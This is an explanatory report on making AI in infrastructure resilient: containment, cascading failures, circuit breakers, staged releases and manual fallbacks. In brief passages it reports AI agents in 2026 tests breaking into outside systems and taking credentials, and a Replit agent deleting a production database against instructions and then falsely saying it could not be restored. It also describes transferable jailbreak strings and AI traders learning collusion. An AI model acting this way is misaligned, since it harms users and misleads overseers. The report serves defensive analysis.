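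That is one way to make an action reversible, which reduces the harm from actions that nobody stops in time. If the company can undo 99% of the 72,700 actions in the first row, it still has to deal with 727 by other means. Undoing the others may also be slow, and restoring yesterday's backup erases the work everyone else did today. The backup has to be stored where the agent cannot delete it.

The isolation of the victims' own systems also mattered. One of the 15 systems that ran the package was a security company's scanner, and the credentials Claude took from it gave it access to more systems. If those credentials had worked only for scanning, the intrusion might have ended there. In the AISI incident, a member of the public who suspected that some code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment made for that purpose.

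### Coding agents in production systems

An AI agent has also caused this kind of damage during ordinary work rather than a hacking test. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted the application's production database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X, calling it "unacceptable" and saying it "should never be possible".

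Masad said that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones and was working on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not change anything. He also pointed to backups that restore a whole project with one click. Separate databases would have prevented the loss, which Lemkin's instruction failed to do, and the backup reversed it.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let it make changes. Amazon disputes the AI's role and blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems.

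Amazon's account and the newspaper's differ on who was at fault, but narrower permissions would have limited the damage whether the bad decision came from the engineer or from Kiro. Any agent working under an engineer's login gets that engineer's permissions, including any that are too broad.

### What isolation costs

A storage agent connected to nothing else can only give advice. Each connection that makes it more useful also creates a way for its mistakes to affect other systems. Tests involve a similar tradeoff, and AISI gave its agents internet access because a sealed network may understate what a model could do to a real target. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk.

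Some of the loss is avoidable. Agents that need the internet only to install software can use a local copy of the packages, which staff check and update. This works badly for agents that follow the news or negotiate with suppliers. People can approve those agents' risky actions instead, but 200 approvals a day, at 30 seconds each, take a reviewer an hour and 40 minutes. The reviewer may soon stop reading the requests carefully, like a plant operator facing constant false alarms.

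OpenAI says its new monitoring uses 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The delays may have been a greater burden than the extra computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to upgraded environments. These included safety and alignment research, which moved first, so the pause also delayed some of the work meant to reduce models' need for containment. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, reports that the security industry is looking beyond traditional sandboxes for ways to control agents without making them useless.

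In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The incidents of 2026 support Anthropic on this. The models that broke into other companies' systems were running in tests, without the safeguards that come with public versions. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. An internal agent may also have logins that no customer would get, such as to the company's source code or the files that make up the model.

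Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to those files, and its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default. It is also building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its tests now have.

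## How can one failure be stopped from spreading to many systems?

Mythos 5 had no direct access to the 15 systems that ran its malicious package, but they all installed software from the same public source. Isolation limits what an AI system can reach directly, but its failures can still spread through things that other systems share, such as a supplier, a power line or a market price.

Suppose fifty towns run their waterworks with the same AI controller, and pipes connect neighbouring towns. If one plant shuts down, its town draws water from a neighbouring town. The pressure there falls below a safety limit, that plant shuts down too, and both towns draw from a third. This is a *chain reaction*, in which each failure causes the next. The plants could also fail together because the vendor sent all fifty a faulty update, without any plant affecting another. This is a *common-cause failure*,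 like the stuck probe that gives both a controller and its trip a false reading, but on a larger scale.

Valves that close automatically between the towns would stop the chain reaction but wouldn't protect the plants from the faulty update. They could make the update more harmful, because a town whose plant had failed could no longer draw water from a town that hadn't yet installed the update. Installing the update in one town first would limit the damage it caused, but a failure could still spread through the pipes.

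The size of a chain reaction depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. If the average is 0.5, one initial failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 failures, including the first. At 0.8 the total is 5, and at 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or more, the reaction may continue until no working systems are left. Small reductions help a lot when the average is just below 1. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8, for example, halves the total.

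Stopping a failure from spreading also depends on how much time operators have to react. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system *tightly coupled* when one step follows another quickly and there is little slack to absorb a delay. Towns that each keep a day's water in a tank are loosely coupled, because operators have a day to react to a neighbour's failure, rather than the perhaps minutes they would have without tanks.

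The best-documented cases come from share trading, office computing and electricity. None of the ones below began with an AI model making a mistake, so for AI they are engineering precedents. (The robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan did involve AI systems, which apparently stopped together because of something they shared.)

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

A *circuit breaker* is a preset rule or device that automatically pauses or disconnects activity when it crosses a threshold. Stock and futures exchanges have used them for decades, and one tripped during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the US regulators for futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) published their joint findings that September in *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

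At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of 500 large US companies. Every minute, the program sold an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

A program that follows a rule to sell 9% of trading volume can drive up its own sales, because those sales add to the volume it measures. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells changes hands once, total volume settles at about 11,000 a minute, and the program sells about 990 of them. But fast traders who buy a contract may resell it within seconds to other fast traders. If each contract changes hands ten times, volume climbs towards 100,000 a minute and the program sells 9,000. Above about eleven times, nothing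 in the rule limits the growth. Regulators reported similar resale in one 14-second stretch, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

By 2:45 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, longer-term investors as a whole had sold about 80,000 and bought about 50,000, so other traders had to absorb the remaining 30,000.

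At 2:45:28 the futures exchange, CME, automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. According to IFM, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. The pause is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the pause lets new buyers come in and fill the waiting stop-loss orders.

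The pause seems to have worked. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. The pause came at exactly the day's low, which is consistent with it having broken the spiral, but with only one event, we can't rule out that buyers were about to return anyway. FIA adds that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

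The pause also covered only the futures, and a breaker on one market does not protect the markets connected to it. At about 2:45, buyers disappeared for many individual shares too, and some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those of a few minutes earlier.

The fund's program followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so it was automation but not AI in the modern sense. The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for such programs but very little for a person. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after big news.

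### Halting a whole stock market

US stock exchanges also have a breaker that stops all share trading. It didn't trip in 2010, and regulators later tightened it. It now compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if it happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

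The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index reached the threshold within about five minutes of opening on 9, 12 and 16 March, and in the early afternoon on 18 March. It closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days. On three of the four days it ended below the level at which trading had halted, but it never fell by 13%. The halts could not change the bad news that investors were responding to. A working group of exchanges and other industry firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, its members had a stake in the system they were judging, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without halts.

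A separate mechanism handles single shares and funds. If a price stays at the edge of an allowed band for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for five minutes. On 24 August 2015 this produced 1,278 halts in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds, which trade like single shares but each hold many. Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, traders buy the fund and sell the shares until the prices match. They can't safely do this when the fund, or many of the shares it holds, may stop trading at any moment. Some funds briefly traded more than 20% below the value of their holdings. Each halt was reasonable for its own security, but together the halts disabled the trading that keeps a fund's price in line with its holdings.

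China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. Both thresholds tripped on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January the breaker ended trading within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening and said the mechanism had drawn prices towards the thresholds.

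### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The Chinese regulator was referring to the *magnet effect*. Suppose the index is down 4%, trading halts at 5%, and an investor needs cash today. The investor might not be able to sell later, so they sell now, which pushes the index closer to 5% and gives other investors the same reason to hurry. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that rational traders could behave this way, in which case having a circuit breaker would make the market more likely to reach the level that triggers it.

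The evidence is mixed on whether price limits draw prices toward them. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied Taiwan, where a price could not move beyond a fixed limit all day. They found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a crash. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction and then normal trading.

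On 7 January in China, the index fell from the 5% threshold to the 7% threshold within a couple of minutes of reopening. It looks like investors rushed to sell before trading stopped again, though people who wanted to sell anyway would have produced the same pattern. The design probably made the rush worse, because the second threshold was only two percentage points below the first and stopped trading until the next day. In the United States, the second threshold is six points below the first and brings another 15-minute wait. A breaker gives people less reason to hurry if they expect to be able to act again soon.

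### A faulty update on eight million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system. This lets it watch for attacks, but also means an error in it can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update to help its software recognise new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than 8 million Windows computers crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed treatment.

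CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 input values that the company's checking tool was written to expect and the 20 that the software supplied. When the software tried to read the 21st value, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The company had no test for an update that used the 21st value. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, the company released this update partly on the basis of tests from March, after several earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble.

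The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure. The same faulty file crashed every affected computer without spreading between them, so disconnecting the computers from each other would have saved none of them. Although CrowdStrike advertises its use of AI, The Stack points out that the component that read the file relied on a regex engine, an ordinary tool for matching patterns in text.

With *staged release*, the supplier sends an update to a small group first and waits before sending it to everyone else. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. The first group can be quite small. Even if a fault crashes only one computer in a thousand, a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one crash. CrowdStrike (2024) says it has since added further stages and checks to its releases. Staged release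 also delays updates, so if an update detects a new attack, customers in the last group stay exposed to it for longer.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). A computer that kept the old version and returned to it after two failed starts would not have needed a technician.

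Staged release works less well for AI because its errors are often less obvious than a crash. Suppose a new version of the dosing controller fails only in heavy storms, which come about once a month. A two-week trial at one plant has less than a 40% chance of including such a storm. Vendors can replay old storm data to the controller before releasing it, or release it first at plants on difficult rivers.

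### What a second supplier changes

Computers running Linux or macOS didn't use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. An organisation with a mixture of systems therefore kept some of them. To see what a second supplier is worth, suppose each supplier has a 1% chance per year of releasing an update that disables all its customers' computers, independently of the other:

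| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least half the computers | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 1% |
| Two suppliers, half the computers each | 2% | 0.01% |

The average loss is the same in both rows, but adding a second supplier makes total failure a hundred times rarer and doubles the chance of losing at least half the computers. This helps a hospital that can treat urgent patients with half its computers. If the hospital needs 60% of them, its chance of closing doubles. It also pays for two contracts and two sets of training, and attackers can look for flaws in two products. Buying from two suppliers helps only if the organisation has also worked out how to operate when only one supplier's systems are working.

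### How data centres unbalanced a power grid

A data centre uses batteries and generators to protect its computers from power cuts. When the voltage from the grid dips, the batteries take over at once, and the generators start if the problem lasts. This switch can unbalance the grid, because electricity supply has to match demand at every moment and the data centre may have been using as much power as a town.

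On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges into the ground, failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. The line's protection cut the current within a few hundredths of a second, then tried several times to reconnect the line, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another voltage dip. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for a total of about a third of a second, according to the times in the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards.

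Some data centres count voltage dips and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, staying on it until a person reconnects them to the grid. In one event, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The whole event removed roughly 1,500 MW.

Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they had never lost this much demand at once. The grid's frequency rose slightly, from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and the voltage rose to 7% above normal before operators brought it down. Nobody lost power, and only the arrester had broken. If the line had tried to reconnect only once, the counters would have reached only two. If different data centres had waited for different numbers of dips, fewer would have disconnected at once.

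Data centre owners have little reason to change this by themselves because, as far as they can tell, the backup worked. POWER Magazine notes that the grid's troubles do not appear as a problem in a data centre's own records.

A second event of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a far larger one on 22 July 2026. In the July event, a mechanical failure took out another line in Northern Virginia, and data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which made data centres using another 1,099 MW switch as well, according to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. This event combined both patterns, because one dip disconnected many sites at once and their disconnection started a chain reaction. The second wave was 37% as large as the first, so the reaction was shrinking. In all, demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4% of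 what PJM was supplying. PJM restored the balance in nine minutes.

These data centres run AI systems, among other things, but their batteries and counters are ordinary electrical equipment. AI matters here mainly because it is driving the growth of large computing sites. PJM supplies about 10,000 MW to such sites and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). If the same share of 40,000 MW disconnected at once, the grid would lose about 15,000 MW of demand, though the new sites may be more spread out.

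### What the grid rules require so far

The remedy is a *ride-through* requirement, which obliges a site to stay connected during brief disturbances. Grid operators have met the problem before. Wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during minor dips, and PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. For data centres, the rules have developed like this:

| Date | Step | Effect |
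|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | NERC alert | Recommends practices for large electricity users |
| 4 May 2026 | Second NERC alert | Recommends seven actions; grid companies must acknowledge it and report back |
| 16 July 2026 | Order from the federal energy regulator, FERC | NERC must file its first standards by 31 December |
| October 2026 | Three standards pass NERC's final ballot | Still need approval by NERC's board and FERC |
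| 16 November 2026 | PJM proposal to FERC | Would make large computing sites ride through disturbances from January 2027 |

Grid companies' replies to the 2025 alert showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for these sites. NERC's next alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), asks them to model how each data centre reacts to a dip, test sites before connecting them, install recorders and set up direct communication with the operators. But it states that nobody will be penalised for not taking these actions. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ended the reliance on voluntary timelines six days before the largest event.

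The three standards would apply to the data centres themselves. According to the August drafts described in *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), owners would have to explain how their equipment disconnects and reconnects, follow the grid operator's instructions and record disturbances. None of the three sets a minimum for ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a disturbance, but NERC is expected to add one in 2027.

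The standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. In May, NERC had been considering 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The higher thresholds would spare smaller companies some paperwork, but 34 sites of 45 MW each would not be covered, even though their combined load would exceed the 2024 loss.

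*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. PJM's proposal would give existing sites a year to comply, and PJM says it would have reduced the effects of the July event. So two and a half years after the first event, NERC has no standard in force that requires data centres to stay connected.

### Would different AI models fail together?

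A second supplier helps only if the two suppliers fail for different reasons. With AI, this is hard to judge from outside. Only a handful of companies build foundation models, the large general models that others adapt into products. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* warns that a flaw in one of these models can pass into everything built on it. Two vendors could sell a town competing controllers that both depend on the same model.

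Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-choice questions, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

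Suppose half of the fifty towns switch to another vendor's controller, and each vendor's controller misjudges one storm in ten. If the two controllers' errors were independent, all fifty towns would get a wrong dose in one storm in a hundred. If the second controller errs in half of the storms the first misjudges, all fifty get a wrong dose in one storm in twenty. That is still better than one in ten with a single controller, but the improvement is much smaller than it would be with independent errors.

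The same applies to deliberate attacks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used small open models to find strings of text that made those models answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on several companies' chatbots, but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. Diversity among models therefore gave some protection, though a customer could not have predicted which model would resist. The break-ins during tests in 2026 involved models from four developers, which suggests that changing developer would not have avoided the problem.

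In markets, the concern is that many AI traders will sell at the same moment. The closest evidence is about a different shared behaviour, avoiding competition. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) let AI traders learn by trial and error in a simulated market. Without communicating, the traders learned to keep their profits high by holding back from competing, partly because they all had the same bias in how they learned. Quiz questions and simulated markets can't show how often real systems will fail together, since real markets also contain people, older programs and circuit breakers. A more useful test would give the same unusual situation to the systems that banks and utilities use and compare what they do.

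### What false alarms cost

A company could protect itself against shared errors with a breaker that suspends all its AI agents when their behaviour looks abnormal. If the breaker checks every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year, and each check has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, it will suspend every agent needlessly about ten times a year. If many companies rely on those agents, each false alarm is itself a common-cause failure, like the data centres that all disconnected from the grid because of a few brief voltage dips.

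Requiring two abnormal readings in a row would reduce false alarms to about one in a thousand years if the readings were independent. They won't be, because a busy afternoon that produces an abnormal reading at 2:00 will probably still produce one at 2:05. Waiting for the second reading also gives a real failure five more minutes to spread. A better compromise may be a breaker that suspends payments and deletions but lets the agents go on reading and drafting. A false alarm would then disrupt less work, so the company could set a more sensitive threshold.

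Restarting also needs planning. NERC warns that data centres could disturb the grid again if they all reconnect at once, and it wants agreements on how fast they return. Similarly, a thousand agents that resume together, each with an hour of delayed payments, could overload the payment system. The company can bring them back in groups, starting with a few whose work somebody checks.

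## How do essential services keep running and recover?

Staged releases and automatic valves limit how many waterworks fail at once, but towns whose controllers do fail still need water. Their supply then depends on what the utility prepared beforehand, such as a full tank, a spare pump and someone who knows how to set chemical doses by hand.

### Seven kinds of preparation

Utilities, hospitals and banks have used the same few methods for decades:

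| Method | At the waterworks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A second dosing computer takes over | Service may not drop at all |
| Spare capacity | Three wells can each supply half the town | One well can fail without a shortage |
| Graceful degradation | Car washes lose water before homes and the hospital | The drop does less harm |
| Manual operation | An operator measures the pH and turns the pump's dial | The drop is smaller |
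| Stockpiles | A full tank, a month's chemicals, a spare pump | The drop comes later and repairs go faster |
| Repair | Engineers reinstall the controller from a clean copy | Service returns sooner |
| Rehearsed response | Staff practise all of this once a year | The other methods are more likely to work |

Of these, redundancy protects least against an AI's mistakes, because a second computer running the same model will probably make the same mistakes, while an operator with a handheld probe makes different ones.

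### How much service is lost?

To compare these methods, engineers can plot service against time. *Lost service* is the area between normal service and the service people actually received. Bruneau, Chang and colleagues (2003) used this area to measure how well communities withstand earthquakes, in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*. If *Q*(*t*) is the fraction of normal service at time *t*, and service is back to normal at time *T*, then

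lost service = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*.

One service-day is a full day of normal service. If service drops by a fraction *D* and then recovers evenly over *T* days, the lost service forms a triangle on a graph of service against time, so the loss is ½*DT* service-days.

Suppose the AI controller fails, the plant's output falls by 60%, and it recovers evenly over ten days. The town loses ½ × 0.6 × 10 = 3 service-days. With a manual fallback, output falls by 30% and recovers over four days, because operators can restart the pumps one by one before the controller is working again. The town then loses ½ × 0.3 × 4 = 0.6 service-days.

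| Case | Drop | Recovery | Service-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 60% | Even, over 10 days | 3 |
| Smaller drop only | 30% | Even, over 10 days | 1.5 |
| Faster recovery only | 60% | Even, over 4 days | 1.2 |
| Manual fallback (both) | 30% | Even, over 4 days | 0.6 |
| No fallback, all-or-nothing repair | 60% | All at once, after 10 days | 6 |

A tank with one day's supply of clean water cuts the loss in the first row from 3 service-days to 2. With the manual fallback, the shortfall is only 0.6 of a day's supply, so the same tank covers all of it and customers may not notice anything.

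The area can mislead, though, because it treats one day without any water as equal to ten days with 10% less. A day without water leaves fire hydrants dry, while people can mostly cope with 10% less by watering their gardens less. A utility should therefore also set a minimum level of service. It should count only water that is safe to drink, because otherwise a plant that keeps pumping untreated water would be counted as having lost no service.

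### Three months without outside connections

The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a demanding target for manual operation. Operators of critical infrastructure should be able to disconnect their vital control systems from the internet and all other networks, including their own office networks, for three months while maintaining critical services. They should also be able to rebuild those systems completely from tested offline backups and spare equipment kept within reach. Operators may have to let non-critical services degrade in the meantime.

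CISA used the same name for its guidance to US operators, in which it asks them to plan to operate in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. In July 2026, CISA and allied agencies published a follow-up guide to building dedicated isolation points into plants, as Plumb (2026) reported in *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*.

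The Australian agency wrote its guidance with state-sponsored hackers in mind, but disconnecting a plant also cuts it off from any AI in a vendor's data centre. To meet the three-month target, a plant must therefore be able to run without that AI, even if the AI never makes a mistake.

Cutting the connection also breaks every automated process that crosses it, and staff have to do that work by hand. The agency cites the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack as an example of how closely the two sides depend on each other. After attackers got into its office systems, the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week.

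Recovery can depend on things that the crisis has taken away. After an engineer reinstalls the dosing software, it may not start until it contacts the vendor's licensing server. CISA asks operators to look for such dependencies in advance, according to Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. Dependencies can also lie outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes how New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

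Drills are the usual way to find these problems. Suppose that switching to manual dosing takes ten steps, and each has a 95% chance of working the first time anyone needs it. The whole switch has only a 60% chance of working. If a drill lets staff find and fix half of the faults, the chance rises to about 78%. The kind of drill also affects which faults staff find. In a tabletop exercise, they only talk through the steps, so they might discover that a phone number is out of date, but not that a valve has rusted shut.

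### What happens to skills that nobody uses?

A manual fallback needs people who can still do the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that reliable automation takes away the practice operators need for the rare occasions when it fails.

The best-known recent measurement comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. They compared only procedures done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points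 for the drop.

However, the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects other researchers' published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. And the number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill. The result is a reason to run better studies, but it is weak evidence for how fast skill fades.

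In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 747 with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft, even those who seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, recognising failed instruments and deciding what to do next. If this carries over to a waterworks, operators will remember how to turn a dial but may struggle to work out the right chemical dose or notice that a probe is stuck.

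New operators may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The study covered only one short session, but staff hired after a utility installs an AI controller will work with it from their first day.

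Practice helps, but it lowers output. According to *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), letting a person do work that the AI does better reduces output today and maintains skill for later. The added expense can be small. Suppose a plant has 90 shifts a month and five operators, each of whom runs the plant by hand for one of those shifts. If manual dosing uses 10% more chemicals, the monthly chemical bill rises by about half a percent.

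Staff numbers are harder to maintain, because the savings from cutting staff often cover the cost of the AI. Keeping one person at a plant around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs, so a company with fifty plants would need 210 operators. If it has cut them to 60 because the AI does the routine work, it can easily send people when the AI fails at one plant. But if a faulty update disables the AI at all fifty, the 60 operators could cover only 21 plants, even working 60 hours a week. San Francisco's robotaxis ran short of remote assistants for the same reason.

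The AI is also likely to fail during a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems in infrastructure can handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, but struggle with cascading failures and crises that go beyond their training. They recommend limiting how much the AI may do on its own. For staffing, this weakness in crises means that operators will probably have to take over during a flood or a blackout, when they are already dealing with other emergencies.

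### When the AI belongs to an attacker

An attacker can use AI against a plant that has no AI at all. Utilities have to prepare somewhat differently for that than for a failure of their own AI:

| | The operator's AI fails | An attacker uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Often in unusual conditions, such as a storm | Whenever the attacker chooses |
| Backups | Usually intact | May be targets too |
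| First response | Switch the AI off | Disconnect the plant |
| If the fallback is manual | Works if staff are in practice | Works if staff are in practice |

Many of the 2026 proposals are about attackers. In November the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* made 18 recommendations to the US government, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The coalition, an industry group, reports that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. It wants plants to use AI to defend themselves too.

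The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a 100-day volunteer project, focuses on "cyber-poor" operators, meaning small or rural ones that lack the money, staff or information to defend themselves. Its organisers think these operators are unlikely to use AI-powered defences. They started from CISA's list of 55 national critical functions and picked those that most directly keep people alive, including electricity, water, medical care and food. Five working groups are studying which failures would do the most damage, what suppliers can offer, what practical advice small operators need, which unconventional defences might work, and how policy could change incentives.

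The sprint's early thinking favours engineering over more security software. The working group on practical advice suggests that operators disconnect what they cannot protect. It is also considering a "Day Without Internet", a drill in which a plant runs manually for a day. The drill would also prepare the plant for a failure of its own AI. The institute plans to present the recommendations on 9 December 2026, according to its announcement, *100 Days Later* (2026).

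AI could also help somebody make a biological weapon. DNA synthesis screening is a safeguard that works outside the AI model. Many researchers order custom DNA from companies, which can check each ordered sequence against known dangerous ones and verify the customer's identity. If a chatbot's safeguards fail and it explains how to build a virus, the supplier may still refuse the order. But AI tools can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the known one. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that screening software missed many such redesigns. After an update, it caught about 97% of those most likely to work. Screening also can't stop orders from suppliers that don't screen.

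### Is it worth paying for a fallback?

A fallback costs money every year and may go unused for decades, so companies are tempted to drop it. Two think tanks argued against doing so in 2026.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, argues that a country that develops advanced AI later but handles accidents better could overtake the leader. He expects "normal AI accidents", a term adapted from Perrow's book on tightly coupled systems, and treats them as a regular cost to be subtracted from AI's benefits. In his illustration, the latecomer's accident costs are just 5% lower.

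Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Say AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the latecomer starts three years behind:

| Leader's accident costs | Leader's net benefit | Latecomer's net benefit | Latecomer catches up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 a year | 10 | 14.5 | About 10 years |
| 10 a year | 90 | 90.5 | About 540 years |

A 5% advantage matters only if accidents consume most of the gains from AI. Jackson acknowledges that resilience gives a smaller advantage in the milder futures, and that accident costs so far have been relatively modest. His illustration also omits the cost of resilience. In the first row, spending 4.5 a year on resilience would erase the latecomer's advantage.

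His practical proposals are persuasive even without the race. Infrastructure operators should keep older or manual ways of working, even if these are less efficient. Businesses should include AI failures in their continuity plans, as they do storms. Data centres should be able to shut down one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off everyone else. Emergency managers know they can cut the power to a burning building, and they should find out now whether they have the legal authority to disconnect a data centre. Most of these measures work even if nobody knows whether an AI, its user or an attacker caused the trouble.

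The Carnegie Endowment's agenda, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), published on 3 December, mainly argues that governments and companies should build resilience into infrastructure AI now, because changes will become difficult and very expensive once plants depend on it. It compares AI to the internet, which has exposed utilities to attacks ever since they began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s. The paper also predicts that AI will gradually displace workers, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course.

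Pendleton and colleagues add that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and that the companies supplying these increasingly use AI. This could make a large blackout harder to end. If grid operators need an AI to plan the restart, and its data centre has lost power, they may be unable to restore the electricity the AI needs to run. The data centre's generators may keep the AI running in the meantime, but only while they have fuel.

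### What the law requires

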